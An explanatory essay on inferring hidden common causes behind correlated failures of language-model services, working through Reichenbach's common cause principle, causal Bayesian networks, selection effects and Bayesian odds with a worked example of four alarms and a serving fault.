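# Inferring Hidden Common Causes Behind Correlated Failures in Learned Systems

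## Failures, monitors and causal networks

A common cause is a variable that influences two or more others. The usual illustration comes from *The Direction of Time* (1956), a posthumous book by the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. Two lamps in a room go out at the same moment. Both bulbs could have burned out by chance, but that would be an unlikely coincidence, so anyone in the room would look for a blown fuse or something else that had cut the power to both. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, sets this passage beside two others from Reichenbach's book, one about actors who fall ill after a shared meal and one about neighbouring geysers that always spout at the same time.

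The same question comes up with learned systems, such as language models and agents built on them, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Suppose a company's language model gets worse at coding, translation and answering medical questions, all in one week. Each decline may have its own cause, or one fault in the machines that run the model may have caused them all. At first the engineers see only the failures, and they have to infer an unobserved common cause from them or conclude that there isn't one.

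The search for a common cause sometimes succeeds. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's developer interface and several file-handling features began to return errors during the same hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to a network maintenance failure at one infrastructure provider, and a second wave later that day to the same provider's automated defences against denial-of-service attacks. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all went down on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, Anthropic to an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected some of its "compute partners". According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by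 near-simultaneous outages* (2026), public information did not establish whether the three outages had a common cause. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* also left the question open.

### Failure indicators

Reasoning precisely about such cases requires representing failures as variables. A failure indicator is a variable that is 1 when the system fails, or an alarm fires, on a given task and occasion, and 0 otherwise. For example, checking one task daily for a year gives a row of 365 ones and zeros.

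Two failure indicators A and B have a positive correlation when they are 1 together more often than their separate rates would lead one to expect:

P(A = 1, B = 1) > P(A = 1) × P(B = 1)

If two alarms each fire on 6% of days and are independent, both will fire on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of days, or about once in nine months. If both instead fire on the same day every few weeks, there is a correlation to explain. The covariance of the two alarm indicators is the fraction of days on which both fire minus the product of their individual rates. Dividing the covariance by the product of the indicators' standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

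Numerical variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in a more complicated way. But as Hofer-Szabó notes, two events are uncorrelated exactly when their indicators are independent, so for variables that are always 0 or 1, the inequality above misses only dependence in the opposite direction. The covariance of two successes equals the covariance of the two corresponding failures, so the monitor can count either.

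### Four alarms and one fault

Here, a monitor is a person, program or model that checks a learned system's outputs and raises alarms. For example, a monitor might check a single language model every day on coding, translation, tool use (calling outside programs such as a search engine) and medical questions. The alarms for these four tasks are labelled A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄.

A serving fault, H, may be behind the correlated failures. Serving means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users, and it can go wrong while the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that users experienced as one decline: requests that went to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug that disturbed the choice of the next word.

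In this example, the fault is present on 2% of days. Each alarm fires with probability 0.60 if the fault is present and 0.05 otherwise. These figures are invented, and real alarms are unlikely to have identical rates, but they keep the arithmetic short.

A causal Bayesian network represents this situation with a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. Here the graph has one arrow from H to each of the four alarms and no others. Whether a cause is direct depends on which nodes the graph includes. If someone added a node for garbled text between H and the coding alarm, H would become an indirect cause of that alarm, even though nothing in the world had changed.

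Under the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), leaving out an arrow from coding to translation also means claiming that the coding alarm does not directly cause the translation alarm, and leaving out any further common cause means claiming that none exists.

The probabilities come one variable at a time. Each variable gets a probability for each of its values given the values of its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents. Multiplying them gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Tian (2012), in *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects*, writes the general rule as

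P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. For the monitor this becomes

P(h, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) = P(h) P(a₁ | h) P(a₂ | h) P(a₃ | h) P(a₄ | h)

On a given day, the chance that the fault is present, the coding and translation alarms fire and the other two stay quiet is therefore 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.40, or about 0.00115. Without the graph, a full description of five yes-or-no variables takes 31 separate numbers. The factorisation takes nine, or only three in this example because all four alarms have the same firing probabilities.

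Multiplying in this way assumes the causal Markov condition, under which each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not one of its direct or indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives one justification, a theorem by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma. Suppose the parents of each variable, plus an error term representing every influence the graph leaves out, determine its value. If the error terms are independent of one another, the factorisation follows. For the monitor, the alarms on fault-free days must therefore have separate origins, such as a badly written coding test on Monday and a wrong reference translation on Thursday. If those false alarms share an origin, the product above is wrong. Such shared origins cause much of the difficulty in tracing hidden sources.

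### What the monitor can see

H is a latent variable, one that belongs to the network but that nobody observes. The monitor's records hold only the four alarms, and their distribution comes from adding up the two possibilities for the fault:

P(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) = 0.02 × (product of the four alarm probabilities with the fault) + 0.98 × (the same product without it)

Each alarm then fires on 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.1% of days. Any two alarms fire together on 0.97% of days, compared with 0.37% if they were independent. The correlation coefficient for a pair is only about 0.10, which would be easy to overlook in a few months of records. The departure from independence is much larger for all four alarms, which fire together on about one day in 385. Four independent alarms with the same individual rates would do so about once in 200 years.

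Many authors omit latent variables from the graph and draw a double-headed arrow between any two variables that share an unobserved cause. *Causal Models* and Tian adopt this notation, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) recommends it for variables that unobserved confounders relate. If one deletes H and draws nothing in its place, the factorisation treats the alarms as independent and gives the two-hundred-year figure. An ordinary arrow from coding to translation could reproduce the correlation between those two alarms, but it would represent one as a cause of the other.

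The shorthand has a serious drawback for monitoring because it doesn't show whether several correlations share a cause. Removing H from the example leaves six double-headed arrows, one for each pair of alarms. Six unrelated faults, each affecting a different pair of tasks, would leave the same six arrows. A double-headed arrow means only that some unobserved cause may link two variables. Anyone who wants to know whether there is one source or several therefore has to keep the latent nodes in the graph.

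### Common causes and common effects

Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a given value. Conditioning on a common cause has the opposite result from conditioning on a common effect, which is easy to do by accident.

In the common-cause case, the probability of a translation alarm over all days rises from 6.1% to 15.8% when the coding alarm fires. But whether or not the coding alarm has fired, the probability of a translation alarm is 60% on days when the fault is present and 5% on other days. The fault screens off one alarm from the other, meaning that they are independent once we know whether the fault is present. Reichenbach built his formal definition of a common cause around this property. A standard example is the barometer, whose falling mercury often precedes a storm. Once the atmospheric pressure is known, the mercury adds nothing to the forecast,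 and a broken barometer that fails to drop makes the storm no less likely.

Selecting data by a common effect can distort the correlation between its causes. Suppose the company keeps an incident log that includes only days when the coding alarm, the translation alarm, or both fired. Inclusion in the log is then a common effect of the two alarms. Every logged day without a coding alarm must have had a translation alarm, but only 15.8% of days with a coding alarm had one. An analyst who studies only the log will therefore find that the two failures tend to exclude each other, although over the whole year they tend to occur together and have a common source.

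Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Glymour's *As Time Goes By* points out that Reichenbach thought two independent causes usually remain independent given their common effect, and proves that they cannot when the variables have two values. Suppose the effect did screen off one cause from the other. The probability of the second cause given the first would then be an average of its probability when the effect occurs and its probability when the effect does not, weighted by how likely the effect is. Learning about the first cause changes the weights, so the average changes too, which means the causes were not independent to begin with. According to Glymour, it took about another thirty years for anyone to link causal graphs and probabilities consistently.

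### Observing and intervening

All the probabilities so far describe what to expect after observing something. In an intervention, someone instead sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, unless someone pushed the mercury down by hand.

In the monitor's network, suppose that an engineer triggers the coding alarm by hand to test the paging system. The alarm is on, just as it would be after a real failure, but its state now reveals nothing about the fault. The graph expresses this by losing the arrow from H to A₁, and the factorisation by losing the matching term:

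P(h, a₂, a₃, a₄ | do(A₁ = 1)) = P(h) P(a₂ | h) P(a₃ | h) P(a₄ | h)

In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention. After this intervention, the translation alarm fires with its ordinary probability of 6.1%, whereas observing a genuine coding alarm would have raised that probability to 15.8%. *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) explains that intervening on a variable deletes both the ordinary and the double-headed arrows into it. Intervening on the coding alarm would therefore delete three of the six double-headed arrows between the alarms.

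An engineer would most like to intervene on H. If she rolls back the faulty software on a day when the fault is present, the probability of each of the four alarms falls from 0.60 to 0.05. Forcing an alarm on or off can show that one alarm does not cause another, but changing the suspected source tests whether it causes the failures. However, she first needs some idea of what the source is.

### The source and its rivals

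An unobserved common cause can be the hidden source that the investigator wants to find and attribute the failures to. It can also be a rival common cause, an unobserved cause other than the suspected one that could produce the same correlation and mislead the investigator.

Suppose that on some days the monitor happens to draw unusually hard test questions for all four tasks, and call this R. The network then has two nodes at the top, each with an arrow to every alarm, and the factorisation becomes

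P(h, r, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) = P(h) P(r) P(a₁ | h, r) P(a₂ | h, r) P(a₃ | h, r) P(a₄ | h, r)

An investigator who has not thought of R will attribute the whole correlation to the serving fault. Observing the fault directly would not fully correct her, because the fault alone no longer screens off the alarms from one another. On days when she knows the servers are sound, the alarms will still tend to fire together, and she may well look for a second server fault when the problem is in the questions.

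A rival cause can also affect the suspected source. Heavy traffic might make the serving fault more likely and, separately, slow the model down until its answers time out and set off the alarms. This is called unobserved confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both a suspected cause and its supposed effect. Days with the fault would then have more alarms than the fault itself causes, and an engineer who repaired the fault on a busy day would find some alarms still firing.

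## When a correlation points to a common cause

Reichenbach turned the example of the two lamps into a general principle. If two events A and B occur together more often than they would independently, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event C causes both. The common cause must also meet four conditions, in which ¬C stands for the absence of C. Two equalities express screening off, with the cause present and with it absent:

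P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A, B | ¬C) = P(A | ¬C) × P(B | ¬C)

Two inequalities require the cause to make each effect more likely:

P(A | C) > P(A | ¬C)

P(B | C) > P(B | ¬C)

Together, the conditions entail that A and B are correlated. Write c for the probability of C, a₁ and a₀ for the probability of A with and without C, and b₁ and b₀ for the same probabilities of B. Because of the equalities, A and B occur together with probability c a₁b₁ + (1 − c) a₀b₀. Taken separately, A has probability c a₁ + (1 − c) a₀, and B has probability c b₁ + (1 − c) b₀. Subtracting the product of these two from the joint probability leaves

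P(A, B) − P(A) P(B) = c (1 − c) (a₁ − a₀) (b₁ − b₀)

Every factor on the right is positive, so the correlation is positive too. For two of the monitor's alarms, the formula gives 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.006, the difference between the 0.97% of days on which both fire and the 0.37% expected under independence. The covariance is this small partly because the fault is rare. If the same fault were present on half of all days, the covariance would be nearly 13 times as large.

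The equalities also limit which candidates can explain a correlation. Hofer-Szabó reproduces Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti's result that a common cause of this kind must have a larger covariance with each effect than the effects have with each other. In the monitor's case, the correlation coefficient between the fault and each alarm is about 0.32, and the coefficient between two alarms is the product of two such numbers, about 0.10. If a software update correlates with the coding alarm more weakly than the coding and translation alarms correlate with each other, the update cannot fully explain their correlation. When two alarms always fire together, a single cause can screen them off only if it always triggers both and neither fires without it.

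### From the general pattern to a particular night

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives probabilities for Reichenbach's example of the sick actors. Two actors in a travelling troupe usually eat at the same restaurants, and the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of nights. Both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.89% if their illnesses were independent.

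Suppose both actors are ill tonight. The probability that they ate tainted food is 0.064 / 0.073, or about 0.877. On roughly one such night in eight, the food was fine and the actors fell ill independently.

Reichenbach's principle therefore supports a type-level claim, which is about kinds of events. In this case, the claim is that something makes both actors ill more often than chance would. The principle alone does not support a token-level claim, which is about one occasion, such as tonight's dinner. Likewise, an engineer may conclude from a year of correlated alarms that her servers have a recurring fault, but she could still be wrong to blame that fault for last Tuesday's alarms.

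Even if the suspected cause was proven to be present on Tuesday, it might not have caused that day's alarms. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) imagines a smoker, Jane Doe, who develops lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer in general, but a strong immune system may have protected her from its effects, and asbestos may have caused her cancer instead. Similarly, a coding alarm on a day with a known serving fault could come from a badly written test that would have set it off even without the fault.

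The principle also requires probabilities. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both go back to a fried dish of the Moors in medieval Iberia, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a shared history is not a correlation. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, but that is a single case. To apply the principle to it, someone would first have to estimate how often each service fails and how often all three would fail together by chance.

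### More than one common cause

Reichenbach's formulation is too narrow because it allows only a single cause that is either present or absent. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Harry and Johnny, two unrelated commuters who normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and like diner cars, so they tend to skip the same trains. Their choices are still correlated among full trains, because both men are more likely to skip a full train if it has no diner car.

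Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that half of the trains are full and that, independently, half have no diner car. Each man skips 90% of trains with both drawbacks, 50% of trains with one, and none of the trains with neither. For any given combination of drawbacks, the two men decide independently. Among full trains, each man skips 70% and both skip 53%, compared with 49% if their choices were independent.

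Letting C stand for the presence of any of several possible causes, as Reichenbach suggested, does not remove the correlation here. Among trains with at least one drawback, both men skip 43.7%, compared with the 40.1% expected if they skipped independently. The correlation disappears only within each of the four combinations of full or not full and diner car or no diner car. The general version of the principle therefore allows a set of common causes and requires independence given every combination of their values. The monitor's serving fault and its unusually hard questions are two such causes, so an engineer has to account for both.

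The causal Markov condition, which justified the factorisation of the monitor's network, extends the same idea from two events to any number of variables and covers chains as well as shared causes. For instance, if a fault affects the coding alarm only by garbling text, the state of the text screens off the alarm from the fault.

Reichenbach's principle follows from the condition. A path between two variables is a chain of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. If two arrows on a path meet at a common effect, the path transmits no dependence unless someone conditions on that effect or on something it causes. Two variables that are correlated without any conditioning must therefore be connected by a path on which no arrows meet this way. If neither variable causes the other, that path must include a third variable from which arrows lead to both, and this variable is their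 common cause.

The condition implies independences but not correlations. An engineer who sees no correlation and concludes that there is no common cause is also assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. Papineau uses the example of birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two influences balance exactly, women who take the pill are no more likely to have thrombosis than other women. A serving fault might also have effects that cancel, if it corrupts some translations but diverts other requests to a backup model that translates better. Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence, but Papineau warns that approximate cancellation can easily mislead researchers with limited data.

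### Direct causes and parallel trends

Before looking for a common cause, an investigator has to rule out that one failure causes the other. Suppose a model writes a script in its coding task and runs it in its tool-use task. A bug in the script will make both tasks fail without any hidden cause. Screening off cannot distinguish this case from a common cause, because a variable in the middle of a causal chain screens off the two ends from each other, as a common cause does. The investigator can instead run the tool-use task with a script known to work. If the tool-use failures then stop coinciding with the coding failures, the bad scripts were responsible. Triggering the coding alarm by hand would not test this, since the alarm can be on while the script is fine.

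Two quantities can also rise together for separate reasons. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example, which he defends in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), uses eight years of figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

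The sea level and the bread price are both above their averages in years 5 to 8. Each is therefore above average half of the time, and they are above average together half of the time. If they were independent, they would be above average together only a quarter of the time. Yet the sea does not affect the price of bread, and Sober sees no plausible common cause. The correlation also depends on which events one counts. Both quantities rise every year, so "the sea level rises" and "the bread price rises" each have probability 1, and events with probability 1 cannot be correlated.

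The monitor might record more translation failures over time as the reference translations go out of date, and more tool-use failures as outside programs keep changing. Suppose the alarm for each type of failure fires on 2% of days in the first half of the year and 10% in the second, and the two alarms are independent within each half. Over the whole year, each fires on 6% of days, and both fire on 0.52% of days instead of the 0.36% expected if they were uncorrelated. The correlation vanishes when calculated separately for each half. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, finds that the correlation in Sober's figures also disappears when only the later years are included.

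But this test can also hide a real common cause. If a serving fault lasted from July through December, it would affect every day of the second half and none of the first, so the alarms would again look independent within each half. The dates when the failure rates changed are more informative. Separate trends would start on the same day only by coincidence, whereas a fault that begins in July should raise all four rates at once.

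### Overlapping definitions

A dart lands at random on a board, where a small region A lies entirely inside a larger region B. Whenever the dart hits A it also hits B, so P(A, B) = P(A), which is greater than P(A) × P(B) as long as B does not fill the board. The two hits are correlated because they are partly the same event, and the throw does not screen them off from each other even though it is a cause of both.

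Monitors produce this kind of correlation whenever two alarms count the same event. The coding alarm might fire when a program does not compile, and the tool-use alarm when any outside program returns an error. If the compiler is one of those outside programs, a single compile error sets off both. Agent pipelines often have nested failure labels like these. Reading the alarm definitions may be enough to find the overlap. If not, an engineer can score the two tasks on separate sets of questions and check whether the correlation persists.

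The problem can be harder to see in combined scores. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers two independent quantities, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference depend strongly on each other, because exactly one of them is always zero. A dashboard that displays "overall quality" and "gap between coding and translation" would have the same defect.

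The obvious remedy is to apply the common cause principle only to distinct events, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinctness is hard to define for events that nearly coincide. Any two strongly correlated events overlap heavily on a diagram of all the possible states of a system, so a definition that excluded every such pair would leave the principle with little to explain.

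### Selected records

Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, illustrates selection with the bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War. Their damage clustered in certain parts of the aircraft because planes hit elsewhere had not come back, not because enemy gunners had aimed at those parts. The statistician Abraham Wald supposedly pointed this out, though Price notes that the story may be apocryphal.

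Failure logs are open to the same error. The incident log described earlier, which left out days without an alarm, made related failures seem to exclude each other. Other ways of collecting data can make independent failures look related. Suppose a model handles 10,000 sessions, and coding and tool use each fail in 10% of them, independently. Both fail in 100 sessions, only coding in 900, only tool use in 900, and neither in 8,100. Users report every session in which both fail, because they lose all their work, but only 5% of the sessions in which just one fails. For comparison, the engineers add 2% of the sessions with no failure. The collection then has 100 sessions with both failures, 45 with only a coding failure, 45 with only a tool-use failure, and 162 with neither. In this collection, tool use fails in 69% of the sessions where coding fails and in 22% of the others. Anyone who analysed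 it without knowing how it was assembled would have good reason to suspect a hidden source.

Anyone who knows how sessions entered the collection can undo the distortion. Dividing each count by the fraction kept (100 by 1, each 45 by 0.05 and 162 by 0.02) restores the original 100, 900, 900 and 8,100. For the incident log, they only need to know that it covers a whole year, because the missing days must be the ones on which neither alarm fired.

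Selection can also remove a correlation that a common cause has produced. Price imagines two rare diseases that both depend on having a Y chromosome. A clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome will find no correlation between the diseases, because the common cause does not vary among its patients. Similarly, if a monitor runs only on healthy servers, its alarms would look independent even if a fault on the other servers was causing users' tasks to fail together.

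### Chance among many pairs

Reichenbach's principle concerns probabilities, but a monitor has only counts, which vary by chance. Two independent alarms that each fire on 6.1% of days will fire together 1.4 times a year on average, but they will do so three or more times in about 16% of years. The serving fault from the example raises the average only to 3.5, so with a single year of data it is easy to mistake unrelated alarms for related ones, or the reverse.

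The risk of mistaking chance for a common cause grows with the number of comparisons. A monitor that watches 40 tasks has 780 pairs of alarms. If none are related and an analyst accepts any correlation that would arise by chance at most 5% of the time, she should expect to accept 39. If she picked out the most striking pair and then calculated its probability as if it were the only one she had examined, she would greatly underestimate how likely it was to arise by chance. She could divide the 5% threshold by the number of pairs (a Bonferroni correction), or test the 39 pairs again on new data, where about two would pass by chance.

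### Whether the counterexamples refute the principle

Reichenbach's principle already allows for chance and direct causation, but philosophers disagree about the other cases. Sober argues that the sea levels and bread prices refute the principle and that attempts to rescue it fail. Kevin Hoover replied that the figures show only an association in a sample. Treating frequencies as probabilities usually assumes independent draws from a stable distribution, which a steadily rising series does not provide. Daniel Steel answered that the correlation is genuine and arises from mixing periods with different probabilities. In *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, Reiss (2007) finds problems both with attempts to explain the example away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences.

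The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with Hoover's defence. Illnesses often last more than a day, so the actors' illnesses also form a time series, and a principle that excluded every time series would lose many of the examples that support it. The same applies to serving faults that last a week. Seven bad days in a row from one fault are much weaker evidence of a recurring pattern than seven separate bad days.

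Cartwright's objection is more fundamental because it concerns screening off itself. *Causal diversity; causal stability* (Cartwright 1999) discusses the Markov condition, and her best-known counterexample is a chemical factory. Each day it operates, the factory has a 0.8 probability of producing a sewage-treatment chemical, and it releases a pollutant if and only if it produces the chemical. Given that the factory is operating, the two therefore appear together with probability 0.8, whereas screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Neither causes the other, and Cartwright stipulates that the process is genuinely random, so no further detail about the factory would predict when it produces them.

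Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, replied that this factory is "nowhere". He wrote that anyone could refute special relativity in the same way, by imagining an object that accelerates past the speed of light. He regards the Markov condition as a very general fact about the world, like the fact that rabbits have no opposable thumbs, and a freak exception would not make it sensible to catch rabbits by their thumbs. He challenged readers to use light bulbs, household chemicals or a computer to build a system without feedback that violates the condition once all the causes are taken into account, and predicted that they would fail. He added that it is easy to produce apparent violations by merging different values of a variable, leaving out common causes, mixing different kinds of system or selecting the sample, and then forgetting that one has done so.

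Daniel Hausman and James Woodward responded to Cartwright's factory example by suggesting that the true common cause is the firing of the chemical process, which happens on 80% of days and always yields both substances. Cartwright answered that her example has no such intermediate step. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2020), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, think Glymour dismissed the case too quickly, since no scientific evidence rules out causes of this kind. They propose that the laws of chemistry add a non-causal dependence between the two products once the factory is running. They compare this to a rich uncle whose will leaves four million dollars to his nephew and six million to his niece, with a coin toss after his death to decide whether the will is carried out. His death does not screen off one inheritance from the other, because under the will either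 both heirs receive their money or neither does.

Hausman and Woodward's repair is the natural first choice for software. Suppose that on 60% of the days when a serving fault is present, it hits the monitor's entire test run, and on the rest it misses the run completely. Ignoring false alarms, two alarms then fire together on 60% of the days with the fault, whereas screening off would require 36%. An engineer who recorded only whether the fault was present would find the alarms still correlated on those days and might look for a second hidden source. If she recorded whether the fault had reached the test run, the remaining correlation would disappear. Cartwright can stipulate that her factory has no such detail to record, but computers usually have it. Glymour's exclusion of feedback does matter for software, though, because services that respond to one another's errors can fail together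 without any outside fault.

The most serious exceptions come from quantum mechanics. Experiments have confirmed correlations between distant measurements that, on widely accepted assumptions, no earlier common cause can screen off. Price argues that even these correlations are a selection effect.

The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the principle is "approximate and derivative, not fundamental". It holds when the other influences on each effect are independent of one another, as they often are for things in separate places. Papineau similarly accepts that correlations from trends and selection are genuine but denies that they are evidence of a causal link, because they do not come from a system of laws with independent outside influences. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes that philosophers look for criteria for when the Markov condition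 holds instead of debating whether it holds universally, and such criteria would also be more useful to someone with a set of correlated alarms.

Meeting the four conditions is not enough to show that something is a cause. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved that for any finite set of correlations, one can enlarge the set of events so that each correlation has something that meets all four conditions. No observed correlation could therefore refute the principle in this form, since a defender could always appeal to a hidden cause. San Pedro notes that in Sober's figures, the event "the year is later than average" screens off sea levels from bread prices and makes high values of both more likely, but he cannot see how a date could cause either one. An engineer can likewise always add a latent variable that accounts for her correlated alarms, but she needs evidence beyond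 that correlation to show that the variable represents a real fault.

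## How far several failures support one hidden source

Suppose earlier incidents have convinced the engineer that the serving fault is real and recurs. She can then ask whether it is present today. In the running example, the fault is present on 2% of days, and each alarm fires with probability 0.60 on those days and 0.05 on others. This morning the coding and translation alarms fired, but the tool-use and medical alarms did not. She can use Bayes' rule, as in the example of the two sick actors, but she now has four results to weigh, and the two silent alarms are evidence against the fault.

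### Odds and likelihood ratios

The prior is the probability of the fault before anyone looks at the day's alarms, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the fault is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49.

The network's factorisation gives the probability that the fault is present and the day's four results occur. It also gives the probability that the fault is absent and the same results occur. Dividing one by the other leaves

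P(H = 1 | a₁, …, a₄) / P(H = 0 | a₁, …, a₄) = [P(H = 1) / P(H = 0)] × [P(a₁ | H = 1) / P(a₁ | H = 0)] × … × [P(a₄ | H = 1) / P(a₄ | H = 0)]

Each bracket after the prior odds is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result with the fault divided by its probability without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 for an alarm and 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, for a silent task. This morning's results therefore change the odds to (1/49) × 12 × 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.52, which is a probability of 0.52 / 1.52 = 0.34. The fault is 17 times as likely as before the tests, but it is still probably absent.

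Because all four alarms have the same rates, only the number that fire matters:

| Alarms | Posterior probability of the fault | Expected days per year | Of these, days with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 291.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 62.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single alarm makes the fault slightly less likely than it was before the tests, because the three tasks without alarms are together stronger evidence than the one alarm. The table also shows that the fault goes unnoticed on 52% of the days when it is present, because no more than two alarms fire and the posterior is 0.34 or lower.

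Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are −3.892, each alarm adds 2.485 and each silent task subtracts 0.865. Three alarms and one silent task give −3.892 + 3 × 2.485 − 0.865 = 2.698. Positive log-odds mean the fault is more likely present than absent. It takes almost three silent tasks to offset one alarm, whatever the other results are.

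The same rule works for any number of hypotheses and for evidence that arrives in stages. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) write it as a chain, with the posterior after one experiment becoming the prior for the next. If the engineer reruns all four tests with fresh questions and again gets two alarms and two silent tasks, the odds rise from 0.52 to 13.3, and the posterior from 0.34 to 0.93. She would learn much less from rerunning the same questions, since a badly written question will fail again whether or not the servers are sound.

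### What silent tasks contribute

If the monitor had checked only coding and translation, the same two alarms would have given odds of 144 to 49 for a shared fault, a posterior of 0.75. The tool-use and medical tasks raised no alarms, which lowers the posterior to 0.34. An engineer who looks only at what failed will therefore overestimate the probability of a shared fault.

The more reliably the fault triggers an alarm, the more a silent task counts against the fault. If each alarm fired with probability 0.95 on fault days, an alarm would multiply the odds of a fault by 19 and a silent task would divide them by 19, so two alarms and two silent tasks would cancel out and leave the probability at its prior of 0.02. If the fault triggered each alarm only 10% of the time, a silent task would barely change the odds, multiplying them by about 0.95.

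Unlike a task that was tested and showed no failure, an untested task provides no evidence for or against a hidden source. The exception is when the suspected fault tends to crash the tests, because a missing result is then evidence for that fault.

### How the answer depends on the prior

The three sets of results multiply the odds by about 25.5, 728 and 20,736. With other priors, they give these posteriors:

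| Prior | Two alarms, two silent | Three alarms, one silent | Four alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.99995 |

Four alarms are enough to conclude that the fault is present under almost any reasonable prior, but with two alarms the conclusion depends on the prior. On an ordinary day, the fault's past frequency is a sensible prior. If the company installed new serving software overnight, and one in ten such updates has introduced the fault, the prior is 0.10 and this morning's two alarms make the fault probable. The prior has to come from information other than the alarms. An engineer who raises it because the alarms fired, and then multiplies by the likelihood ratios, counts the same evidence twice.

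### Explaining away

An alarm is weaker evidence for the fault once something else explains the alarm. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the standard example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but a homeowner who hears the alarm and has just felt the ground shake has less reason to fear a burglar. This effect is called explaining away. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), following Pearl, describes it as one of the patterns that probability theory shares with common sense. It comes from conditioning on a common effect, which is also why related failures seemed to exclude each other in the incident log.

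Suppose that the coding test is corrupt on 4% of days, independently of the fault, and that a corrupt test sets off the coding alarm with probability 0.90 by itself. Corrupt tests then account for most of that alarm's false alarms. A common way to combine causes is the noisy-OR rule, under which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of triggering the effect:

P(A₁ = 1 | h, t) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)ʰ × (1 − m₂)ᵗ

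Here t is 1 if the test is corrupt and 0 otherwise, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the fault and the corrupt test, and b is the background rate from everything else. With m₂ = 0.90, keeping the alarm's overall rates at 0.60 and 0.05 requires m₁ to be about 0.58 and b about 0.015.

Suppose every alarm except the medical one has fired, so the posterior is 0.94, and the engineer inspects the coding test. If the test is corrupt, the coding alarm would fire with probability 0.96 if the fault is present and 0.90 if it is absent. The alarm's likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 1.06, and the posterior falls to 0.57. The fault remains more likely than not because the translation and tool-use alarms still support it. If the test is sound, the likelihood ratio rises to about 40 and the posterior to 0.98. Checking for other explanations can therefore strengthen the case for a fault as well as weaken it.

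By contrast, a silent task has a likelihood ratio of 1 − m₁, or 0.42, whether or not the test is corrupt, because under the noisy-OR rule a task is silent only when every cause present fails to trigger the alarm.

Finding an alternative cause for an alarm can raise the posterior probability of a server fault. If corrupt tests failed only on faulty servers, finding a corrupt test behind an alarm would be evidence that the server is faulty. The same is true if careless software updates tend to corrupt tests and break servers together.

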